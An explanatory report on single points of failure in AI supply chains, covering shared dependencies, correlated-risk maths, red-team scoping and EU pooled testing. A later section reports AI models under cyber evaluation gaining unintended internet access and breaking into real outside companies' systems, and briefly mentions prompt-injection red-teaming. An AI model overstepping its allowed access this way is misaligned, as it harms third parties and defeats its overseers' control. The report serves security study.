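# How red teams find single points of failure in AI supply chains, and how fixes are prioritised

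## What AI systems are built from and what red teams look for

The AI supply chain is everything an organisation obtains from others to build and run an AI system: code, models, data, computing, services, and the tools that build and release them. A red team is a group with permission to test an organisation by acting as an adversary would. In a supply chain, the team can look for single points of failure. A single point of failure is a component whose failure or compromise stops or exposes everything that relies on it, because nothing else can replace it in time.

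Many organisations would struggle to list what they depend on. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), reports that 78% of workshop participants had limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. The accompanying survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

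### One question and the software that answers it

Suppose a travel firm runs a chat assistant, and a customer asks, "Can I still cancel my trip to Lisbon?" The question first reaches the application, which is the firm's own code built on a web framework that someone else wrote. The framework handles the incoming connection.

A general-purpose language model does not contain this firm's cancellation terms, so the application looks them up. Beforehand, a data pipeline split the firm's documents into passages, and a small model converted each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The application converts the question in the same way, fetches the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the text it sends to the language model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The firm, or anyone else who gains write access, can change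 the documents at any time without touching the language model.

The application then sends the text to a model gateway, which is software that forwards requests to several model providers and stores the keys to their services. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway. With a gateway, developers do not have to write separate code for every provider, but one program then holds all the keys. The gateway sends the request either to an outside provider or to an inference engine on machines that the firm controls. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is software that runs a trained model and serves its answers to many users. It loads the model, a very large file of learned numbers called weights, and translates the model's operations into instructions for the graphics processors. A filter may block or rewrite the answer before the customer sees it.

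Somebody gathered and cleaned the model's training data. Somebody ran training code, probably built on the PyTorch library, to produce the weights, and then uploaded them to a model repository, a public site from which others download trained models. The best known is Hugging Face, which hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. The developers of the gateway and the engine put their source code through a build and release pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published package. A pipeline needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) to publish, so an intruder who takes control of it can publish under the project's name.

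### Four layers

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sorts the software behind AI systems into four layers. Three correspond to stages in building and running a system, and the fourth underlies the other three.

| Layer | What its software does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Collects, cleans and labels data; builds the searchable stores that applications query | Apache Kafka, Label Studio, FAISS |
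| Training | Produces models from data, adapts existing models, records and distributes the results | PyTorch, JAX, MLflow, Hugging Face Hub |
| Inference | Combines a model with prompts, retrieved documents, tools and filters, and serves the answers | LangChain, Guardrails AI, vLLM, Ray Serve |
| Cross-cutting substrate | Packages, builds, deploys and monitors the software of the other three layers | Kubernetes, Argo CD, Terraform, Prometheus |

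Little in the substrate is specific to AI, and it may be the most rewarding layer for a red team. Training jobs and live services often start from the same container image, a ready-made bundle of programs and system libraries. When NVIDIA changes one of its published images, the change reaches every training job and service that builds on the new version. A single pipeline may also build those images, publish packages, export models and deploy them. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects, which brought in 11,508 further packages, and found that the substrate accounted for most of the indirect ones.

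The four-layer map leaves out physical equipment. Plexal and GCSCC use five layers, from hardware to user interfaces. Anyone worried about losing access to chips needs this wider map, but the four layers are usually enough for testers who examine software.

Testers can learn much more about a component that people wrote than about one produced by a training run. An engineer can read source code, compare two versions line by line and sometimes rebuild a package to check that it is identical to the published one. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show whether the weights have changed since publication, but not how they were produced. Repeating the training cannot confirm this either, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights.

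### Dependencies, and the words for how they fail

A dependency is a component that a system needs. It is direct if the system's makers chose it and transitive if it is there because another component needs it. If a sandwich shop buys bread from a baker, who buys flour from a mill, the bread is a direct dependency of the shop and the flour is a transitive one. The shop's owner may never have heard of the mill, but bad flour will still ruin the sandwiches.

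The travel firm is in the same position. Its engineers chose vLLM, which depends on Starlette, a Python library for handling web requests. LiteLLM also uses Starlette, so Starlette is a shared dependency, a component that several otherwise separate systems or organisations rely on. *BADHOST* (2026), a disclosure by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security audits of open-source software, describes a flaw in how Starlette interpreted part of an incoming request. Outsiders could use the flaw to get past access checks in programs built on the library. When several systems fail together because they contain the same weakness, it is called a common-mode failure.

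In a cascade, by contrast, a failure or compromise in one system causes the next one, for example through a stolen credential. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to get into LiteLLM's build and release pipeline. They then published a version of the gateway with hidden code that copied cloud credentials and other keys from the machines where it ran. Each key could give access to another system that had no flaw of its own. The remedy is credential rotation, which means revoking a key or token and replacing it with a new one, because removing the bad package doesn't stop attackers from using keys they already have.

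A component's reach is the number of systems or organisations affected if it fails or is compromised. Working it out requires knowing who uses what, so suppliers can provide a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. Even a complete list can miss dependencies between components. For instance, a search index works only with the model that produced its numbers, but no package manager (the tool that fetches and checks a program's components) enforces that pairing. If an engineer replaces the model and forgets to update the index, the application keeps running but retrieves the wrong passages without warning.

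A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a package was built. It helps against forged packages from unknown sources, but much less once an intruder controls the legitimate pipeline, because the pipeline will then sign the intruder's package too.

Known flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public register of vulnerabilities. The Starlette flaw is CVE-2026-48710. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) is a separate entry for a related login bypass in vLLM, which affects versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. One upstream weakness can therefore lead to more than one CVE number. The CVSS scale rates technical severity from 0 to 10. Starlette's flaw received 6.5, or "Moderate", though its discoverers consider it critical, according to SecWest's *BadHost*.

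### Three kinds of testers

People use "red team" for two different jobs, and a third group that is not usually called a red team does much of the work on shared components.

A model red team tests a model's behaviour by trying to make it produce material it should refuse, give away private data or obey instructions hidden in a document. Red teams have automated much of this work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model generates the attacks, the target model responds and another model judges the responses. The failures red teams find can be hard to fix. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that changing a few lines of code often fixes an ordinary software flaw, whereas researchers have spent over a decade studying manipulated images that fool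 image classifiers, with little progress towards a solution.

A security red team attacks an organisation's systems with its permission. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes such an assessment as a simulation of real malicious operations, carried out at the organisation's request, to test how well the organisation detects and responds to them. Before starting, the team and its host agree on rules of engagement that specify which systems the team may touch, which adversary it should imitate, where it must stop, and who will hear about the results. Within those limits, the team takes whatever route works and may never need to examine a model.

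A vulnerability researcher looks for flaws in a product, often without a commission, and reports them to its makers. The researcher studies the software itself, wherever it runs, so a single finding can matter to thousands of organisations that never hired the researcher. The categories can overlap, as they did in the Starlette case. An expert at the security company X41 D-Sec found the flaw by hand during an audit of vLLM. OSTIF managed the audit, and the Alpha-Omega Project, which funds open-source security, sponsored it. The expert was hired for the work, but the product was public and the findings became public.

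Security red teams and AI red teams have had little to do with each other. Sinha and colleagues plotted the coverage of 69 papers on security red teams and 99 on AI red teams, drawn from an earlier review. None of the security papers noted a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding software, including release pipelines, or analysing it for vulnerabilities. These counts cover only published work, and some teams surely do more than they publish.

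*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team ran between 2021 and October 2024, covering over 100 products. The products are either models, typically hosted on a cloud service, or systems that build models into assistants, plugins and other applications. Each attack is described by the system, the person the team imitated, the techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible and the resulting harm. When planning an operation, the team starts with a harm that could plausibly occur, then works out how someone might cause it.

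One of Microsoft's five case studies involves a supply-chain flaw. An AI service that processed video contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source package for handling video and audio. Without having to trick a model, an attacker could upload a specially made video file that caused the service to send requests to internal resources that outsiders should not reach. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which limits the damage if another flaw appears. The other four case studies concern how models behave: a vision model that obeyed forbidden instructions written across an image, an automated telephone scam, a chatbot's replies to users in distress, and gender stereotypes in generated pictures.

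### Why so much of the evidence comes from elsewhere

Commissioned red-team reports are mostly confidential because they explain how to break into the client. Microsoft's paper is a rare public account, but most of its 80-odd operations appear only as general lessons. The European Central Bank oversees TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms with simulated attacks, and its *Guidance for the TIBER-EU Test Summary Report* (2020) classes even the summary of a test as "highly confidential". British regulators used to share the results of their own programme, CBEST, only with the participating firms, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish aggregated findings. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) combines 13 assessments without attributing a weakness to any firm. It lists the compromise of a supplier among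 the most frequent attack scenarios and warns that one such breach could hit several organisations at once.

CISA is the main exception. In 2023 it published a detailed account of a red-team assessment of a large critical infrastructure organisation, followed in 2024 by one of a federal civilian agency, and it has published more since. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes the latest case, in which the team took full control of two organisations' networks. Defenders at one isolated machines within minutes, while the other learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it. These accounts are useful for understanding how intruders move and how defenders miss them, but they cover particular organisations and contain little about which AI components those organisations share with others.

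Published tests of AI models do not fill the gap. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) collects six red-teaming exercises from public reports and news stories, covering systems such as GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat. It also notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods.

Much of the public evidence on weak points in AI supply chains therefore comes from vulnerability researchers' disclosures and from real attacks. Both sources probably lean towards open-source software. Anyone may download and examine vLLM, but researchers who probe a commercial model service often have no legal protection under the provider's terms, as Sinha and colleagues observe. Attacks become public only if someone notices and discloses them. A long list of known flaws in an open-source package may mean that the package is unusually weak, or just that more people have examined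 it.

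## Why a shared weakness differs from an individual bug

A bug in code that only one firm runs can directly expose only that firm. If the same bug is in a library that 200 firms run, the average yearly damage may be no higher, but the worst year is far worse.

### Same average, worse worst year

Suppose each of 200 firms has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, 200 × 0.02, or 4, firms will be compromised each year. If the chances are independent, meaning that one firm's compromise makes another's neither more nor less likely, the count stays fairly close to 4. It typically differs from that average by about 2 (the standard deviation). More than ten firms would be compromised in the same year only about once in 400 years.

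Now suppose that the 2% is the yearly chance that attackers compromise a single component on which all 200 firms depend, and that they have no other way in. The expected number of compromised firms is still 4 a year, but the standard deviation is 28, because no firms are compromised in 98 years out of 100 and all 200 are compromised in the other two.

Most real groups lie somewhere between these extremes. A general formula gives the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

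variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

Here n is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of compromise, and r is the correlation between any two firms. The correlation is 0 if compromises at the two firms are unrelated and 1 if either both firms are compromised or neither is. Each firm alone contributes p(1 − p) to the variance in the number of compromised firms, for a total of n p(1 − p). Each firm's correlation with each of the n − 1 others adds a further r p(1 − p).

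With r = 0, the variance is 3.92 and the standard deviation is about 2. With r = 1, the bracket equals 200 and the standard deviation is 28. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bracket 20.9 and the standard deviation about 9, more than four times its value at r = 0. The average correlation is about 0.1 if 63 of the 200 firms rely on the component and the other 137 have independent risks. In that case, about 3 firms fall in most years, but about 66 fall in two years out of 100.

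Insurers care about this because they depend on pooling risk. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, explain that an insurer with many similar, independent clients can base its premium on the expected claim plus a safety margin. If risks are independent and the invented group grows from 200 firms to 2,000, the standard deviation falls from about half the expected number to about a sixth. With r = 0.1, the standard deviation stays above twice the expected number, however many firms join.

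Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, therefore model interruptions that strike an insurer's clients one by one separately from a cloud provider's failure, in which all its users lose service for the same length of time. They advise insurers to balance their clients across providers, much as insurers of climate risks avoid covering too much in one place. They note that few such mass events have occurred, apart from worldwide attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. With so little history, any value of r for AI software is mostly a guess.

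### Common-mode failure and cascade

A common-mode failure can affect victims that have no contact with each other, whereas a cascade needs a path from one victim to the next. Awiszus and colleagues call the first kind of risk "systematic" and the second "systemic". Lopez and Nkameni use "systemic" for a shared outage, which is the first kind, so the two are easy to confuse.

A common weakness and a cascade need different mathematics. Awiszus and colleagues model a common weakness with a random factor, such as the discovery of a flaw in popular software, that raises every firm's rate of incidents at once. Once that factor is known, the firms' incidents are treated as independent. That independence fails in a cascade, where each compromise changes the chances of the next, so modellers use methods from epidemiology.

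A cascade can also raise the average number of compromises. In the earlier example, 200 firms with independent risks had 4 expected compromises. If each compromise causes half a further one on average, the first 4 lead to 2 more, those 2 lead to 1 more, and the total approaches 8. If each causes 0.9 of a further compromise, the total approaches 40, or somewhat less as attackers run out of new victims. If each causes 1 or more, the chain may continue until few targets remain.

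Defenders also have to respond differently to the two patterns. Against a common weakness, a firm that installs the fix protects itself but not the other 199, and isolating the firms from one another doesn't help. Against a cascade, breaking one link protects everyone further along the chain, even if their own flaws remain. Short-lived keys and separate credentials for each system can break a link. An attack may combine both patterns, as the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 did.

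### How firms come to share a weakness

The simplest way for systems to share a weakness is to run the same component, as the programs built on Starlette did. The component's maintainers can fix the weakness in one release, although every firm still has to install the new version.

Copied code is harder to trace. A developer who pastes part of another project into a new one creates no formal dependency, so the original may not appear in the new project's bill of materials. Fixing the original leaves the flaw in the copies. An unsafe way of using the messaging library ZeroMQ spread between inference engines through copying.

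Two firms that have no code in common can also share a weakness, because both trust the same supplier or accept the same credential. For example, one contractor may hold an administrator's key to both. Lopez and Nkameni describe the 2021 fire at a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud, in which some customers lost their backups because they were stored in the building that burned down. A software update can't fix this kind of weakness, so the firms have to replace the credential or find a second supplier that is independent of the first.

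### Why the owners spend too little

Suppose a compromise costs a firm £100,000. A 2% yearly chance of compromise then costs it £2,000 a year on average, whether the source is a bug in its own code or a component it shares with other firms. The two risks look identical to the firm, and a severity score doesn't distinguish them either, because it doesn't count how many firms would be compromised at once.

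Suppose a thorough audit of the shared component costs £50,000 and cuts the chance of compromise from 2% to 1%. Each firm would save £1,000 a year on average, so none has a reason to buy the audit alone. Together the 200 firms would save £200,000 a year, four times the price. They could split the bill at £250 each, but each firm would save more if the other 199 paid for it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar market failure in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm falls on others, comes late or is hard to trace. They add that competition penalises firms that delay a release for more testing. The report discusses developers of AI models rather than users of shared code, but in both cases whoever pays for the precaution gets only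 part of the benefit.

Someone who sees the whole group has more reason to pay. Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, observe that classes of cyber risk differ in how strongly failures are correlated. A firm can notice that its own machines tend to fail together, but only someone who insures or oversees many firms, such as an insurer or a regulator, can see correlation between them. A charitable funder can also pay, as Alpha-Omega did when it sponsored the audit of vLLM.

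Even a willing funder has to find out which organisations share which components. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships between about 9,700 organisations. They warn that the map lacks private deals and is densest around the large model providers where their search began. It could easily omit a small maintainer whose library many organisations use.

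### A few models under many applications

Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one of these models can spread to every application built on it, across several sectors at once. Developers and regulators struggle to track all of a model's uses, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult. Repairs after release disrupt the services that depend on the model.

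This warning describes a structural risk without measuring it. The accompanying chart shows where developers produced notable models in 2024 (64.5% in the United States, 24.2% in China), but not how many hospitals or banks rely on any one of them. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that little research existed on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

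Switching to another developer's model may help less than a buyer expects. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that separately developed models can come to process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that large overlaps in training data, or training on text produced by other models, could make such shared failures worse. How strongly models' errors coincide directly affects r and has to be measured.

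Researchers call widespread reliance on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even when nothing causes the shared algorithm to fail. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate one from a vendor, which gives every customer the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

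If both firms use the vendor, the second to hire gets the vendor's second choice, including any mistake in the ranking. A recruiter working independently would have judged the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two mild conditions, there is always some level of vendor accuracy at which each firm does better by using the vendor, whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

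In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalise the model to any number of firms and rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.) They prove a bound on the loss: when each firm makes its own best choice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total. They call this result reassuring. The proof assumes, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings can violate that assumption without limit, the bound disappears. An attacker who controlled a shared ranking system could violate it on purpose, so the result is reassuring about ordinary use but not about compromise.

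Each firm can choose sensibly and all of them can still end up worse off. This general point from the two papers applies to software, although neither paper is about security and firms that run the same library do not compete for it as employers compete for a candidate.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared parts make systems fail together. They measured how often every system failed the same person, then divided that rate by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. Any two of the 200 invented firms with r = 0.1 would both fall in the same year 5.9 times as often as two independent firms, which is a ratio of 5.9.

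Shared training data reliably raised the ratio in their experiments on three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. Shared foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers. Failures overlapped more when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer on top than when they adjusted the model itself. The tests used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are old and small by current standards, and measured ordinary errors, not attacks. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that r = 1 whenever two products use the same model.

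### The case for sharing

Sharing a component can still be worthwhile. If the 200 firms each built their own, giving every component the same £50,000 audit as a shared one would cost £10 million in total. Most would go unaudited. Bommasani and colleagues point out that sharing spreads the cost of good tools and passes each improvement to everyone who uses them. Cen and colleagues similarly argue that organisations that specialise in one part of the work become better at it, though the resulting dependence can turn a local shock into a wide one.

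Financial regulators debated shared dependence on cloud providers before AI made the question urgent. In 2019, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, noted in *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* that economies of scale may lower costs, and it found no immediate threat to financial stability. Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021) added in *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, an article for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), that cloud providers invest heavily in security and can make their clients more resilient. Few financial firms are large enough to build comparable security themselves.

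Langton (2022), in the Canadian financial press article *Cloud outsourcing poses systemic risk*, reported a later ESMA paper's finding that cloud providers "need to be significantly more resilient than firms" for outsourcing to reduce the risk to the whole system. How much more resilient depends on how damage grows with the number of firms compromised. If 200 compromised firms do exactly 200 times the damage of one, a shared component is an improvement once its yearly chance of compromise drops below 2%, the chance for each component it replaces. If damage instead grows with the square of the number, because repair crews run short and customers have nowhere else to go, the shared component breaks even at about 0.05%, so it must be 40 times safer than the components it replaces.

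That is a demanding standard for a volunteer-run library, though perhaps not for a very well-funded provider. The ESMA paper also suggested an independent backup service, according to Investment Executive. If two independent services each have a 2% chance of being down at a critical moment, the chance that both are down is 0.04%. A backup restores service, but it doesn't protect data that attackers have already copied, and it can fail along with the original if both are in the same building.

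Firms can also split among a few components. The table uses the same invented group and assumes that each component has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, however many users it has.

| Components, with equal numbers of users | Expected firms compromised in a year | Standard deviation | Firms lost when one component falls | Chance that at least one falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 28 | 200 | 2% |
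| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 4% |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 50 | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 18% |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 98% |

Going from one component to two halves the number of firms that a single failure can affect, while going from ten to 200 adds much more code for a much smaller gain. These gains assume that each component's chance of being compromised stays at 2%, which may not hold. If four projects split the maintainers and reviewers who used to look after one, each might become less safe. At 4% each, the expected number of compromised firms doubles to 8, and the standard deviation rises to about 20, the same as for two components at 2% each. However, splitting also makes each component less attractive to attackers, since one with 50 users is worth less of their effort than one with 200. Which effect is larger will differ from component to component.

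Standardisation is the better choice where maintainers can find and fix flaws quickly, users install updates promptly, and the group could survive a week in which every member is exposed at once. It suits code that is hard to write safely, such as encryption, because 200 home-made versions would probably contain far more than one mistake between them. Variety is better where repair is slow, nothing can replace the component, and losing every copy at once would do much more damage than the same losses spread over several years. This is the case for a group of hospitals that all use one hosted model to sort urgent cases. They would gain little from adding a second product that calls the same model under another name.

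## Setting the scope of the exercise

A test's scope is the core of its rules of engagement and sets out what the testers may attack and what they are trying to learn. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, lists what the rules usually contain: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, a duty to report any contact with live data, and rules for keeping and destroying evidence.

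### Losses, assets, access and stopping

The travel firm with the chat assistant might fear three losses: theft of the keys in its gateway, tampering with the model or the documents it draws on, and the assistant going down in the middle of August. Testers would look for each in a different place. Keys sit in the gateway, on build machines and sometimes in developers' own files. An intruder who wants to alter the model needs write access to the firm's stored weights, or a way to swap the file before the firm downloads it. An outage at a provider could stop the assistant without any intruder. If the scope is just "test the assistant", a team could spend three weeks trying to get rude replies from the chatbot and never look at the keys.

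The losses determine which assets are in scope. In a supply-chain exercise, those assets should include systems that customers never see, especially the firm's own build and release pipeline.

The firm also chooses where the testers start. With only a customer's account, they have to find their own way in, which is realistic but may take up most of the time. A developer's account gives them the same access as a thief who has stolen a developer's password. Often the most useful start is a harmless test program on a build machine, standing in for a package that attackers have poisoned. The testers can then measure how far such a package would get without poisoning a real one, but they won't learn how likely a poisoning is.

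Stop conditions cover situations that the planners did not foresee when they wrote the target list. For example, a tester who tries a stolen key may gain access to another company's account within seconds. The scope therefore has to name the events that end the test, the person to call, and someone with the power to shut everything down.

### Tests that stop at the model

AI laboratories release each major model with a system card, which reports how they and outside testers evaluated the model. In May 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat argued that these evaluations cover only the model. It pointed to four incidents, none involving an attack on a model, that hit OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta within 50 days: the LiteLLM compromise, a malicious release of the TanStack web packages, a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and a packaging mistake that exposed the source code of Anthropic's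 own coding agent.

VentureBeat listed six areas that model evaluations leave out:

- build runners, the machines that carry out a pipeline's steps
- the signing and publishing of packages
- a human check of a package's contents before release
- scripts that run when someone installs a package
- the credentials of outside maintainers
- the way coding agents' containers handle outside input

VentureBeat's boldest claim is that no system card, no evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and no exercise by the testing company Gray Swan has ever covered release pipelines, but it cites no search of the cards to support "ever". The laboratories' later statements fit a narrower version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide hardening programme that began in April. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights,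 blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and used its own models to look for weaknesses in its isolated environments. It also uses software to review changes to infrastructure code. Much of this could help protect a build runner, but the post mentions no test in which anyone attacked the release pipeline as an adversary would.

OpenAI's newer arrangements have a similar gap. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had promised Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" as outside assessors. The firms may see source code where an evaluation needs it, but the assignments ITPro describes concern the models' behaviour, training and monitoring.

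However, VentureBeat exaggerates when it suggests that laboratories consistently fund only the red-teaming of models. OpenAI says it was already hardening its pipeline when the TanStack attack reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings. A breach does not prove that nobody tested, and companies seldom publish such tests. Outsiders had also examined at least one of the six areas. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found the Codex flaw, and OpenAI fixed it before the public disclosure.

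VentureBeat proposes that buyers ask every AI supplier whether it red-teams its release pipeline, when the last assessment took place, and what it covered. A supplier that has done such an assessment should find these questions easy to answer.

### Who can give permission

The customer usually cannot check the answer by attacking the supplier, because only whoever controls a system can authorise a test of it. The travel firm can let testers break into its own application, but not into the systems of the company that hosts its language model. Without that company's consent, the testers could be committing a crime, and an attack that went wrong might cut off other customers who had not agreed to the test.

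Open-source software is a partial exception. The firm can download vLLM and attack its own copy without asking anyone, but the project's source-code account, its release pipeline and the public registry that distributes the package belong to other people.

That leaves four main ways to get evidence about a supplier.

| Option | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A contract clause that gives the customer a right to test, or obliges the supplier to commission tests | How the live service holds up against the agreed attacks | Everything, until someone uses the clause |
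| The supplier's own test report | That a tester examined certain parts on a certain date, and what the supplier chose to share of the results | Parts outside that test, later changes, and the customer's own connection to the service |
| A replica in a laboratory | Flaws in the software, and how far a compromised component could reach into a copy of the customer's systems | The supplier's real settings, staff and credentials |
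| A joint test by several customers | Weaknesses in the live service, and the routes from it into several customers at once | Anything the supplier declines to include |

A large provider has little reason to negotiate a special clause with a small customer, so a small firm will usually have to combine the provider's report with a replica. A report is worth more if the tester was independent. FMA's *DORA*, from Austria's financial regulator, accepts third-party certificates as evidence of testing if the issuer is independent and suitably qualified.

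### Pooled tests under EU financial rules

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates how financial firms manage technology risks. Article 26 requires some of them to carry out threat-led penetration testing. Springlex's *Article 26 Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes* gives the legal definition of this testing as a controlled red-team test of a firm's critical live systems, tailored to the firm and modelled on the methods of real attackers.

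Firms that regulators identify must run tests at least every three years, though a regulator may ask for more or fewer. According to Cyberday's *Article 26*, each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. The firm has to identify the systems that support those functions, including any it has outsourced. A chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens would probably not count as critical, but a model that decides which payments to block might.

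If a supplier supports a function within the test, the financial firm remains responsible for getting the supplier to take part, as Cyber Management Alliance's *DORA Resilience Testing Requirements* explains. A firm that runs an important service in the cloud may therefore have to pass the requirement on by contract, according to GRC Solutions' *What financial entities and ICT suppliers must do*. The control team, which manages the test, can include the supplier's staff under the definition in Glama's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*.

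Suppose three banks and a chain of hospitals use the same hosted model gateway. A live test for one bank might slow the hospitals' service or expose their data. Where the parties can reasonably expect that kind of harm, Article 26 lets the bank and the gateway company agree in writing on a pooled test. The gateway company then hires the outside tester, one designated bank directs the exercise, and the other two take part. The banks learn about the live service they all depend on, and the gateway company goes through one exercise instead of three, which it can plan around its other customers.

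Pooling still requires the consent of the gateway company, which "may agree" but doesn't have to. The hospitals share the risk but are excluded from the test because they are not financial firms. DORA defines a supplier as an undertaking that provides technology services, which probably excludes a volunteer-run library such as Starlette. It is also hard to see who would sign on the library's behalf.

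### A tester that several laboratories shared

A testing company can also be a shared dependency. Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated networks in which AI laboratories measure how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. The laboratories reduce or switch off safeguards for these tests, so it is very important to keep the networks isolated.

On 5 August 2026 Meta said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, access to the internet. The model then broke into an outside company's service, Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The Irish Times'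 *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known since the end of July but felt that the incidents did not require public disclosure. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that the company had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

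Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the partner in all three incidents that it disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an evaluation that Irregular built. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed a case from Irregular's tests and distinguished that case from its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

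Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. The scenario's fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Irregular's check for such overlaps had missed it. Anthropic's account doesn't quite match, because each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. All three involved an unintended internet connection, so that fault seems to have affected more scenarios than the shared name did.

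Anthropic, the customer, and Irregular, the tester, misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked every route before the tests began. The prompts said the models had no internet access but did not limit where they could look for their target. Nobody monitored the logs closely enough, so the fault went unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It checked 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI, another customer, two days later.

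SC Media's commentary argues that the tester's environment can be wrong even when the customer's scope is correct. It proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run, listing the environment version, the actual network access, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. A tester who later finds a serious fault in an environment should have to tell every customer whose runs used it, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Anthropic's experience supports the proposal. Its first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and it found the January incident only in August, while gathering material for an outside review. With reliable records of network access, Anthropic could have looked up many of these runs instead of searching for them.

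Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep cyber evaluations offline by default and to verify the isolation before each evaluation. It also asks for limits to be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, and for monitoring that ends any run that leaves its scope. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials and shutdown procedures that the operators have tested.

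Irregular has promised clearer documentation, better monitoring and a fresh check of fictional names before each run. Its public account gives no dates or measurable criteria, so customers will have trouble verifying whether it keeps these promises. One critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

### An example scope

The travel firm in this example runs its own gateway and inference engine, and sends harder questions to a hosted model. All details are invented.

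| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether one compromised package or supplier could let an attacker steal the firm's keys, change the assistant's answers about cancellations, or halt the assistant for more than four hours. |
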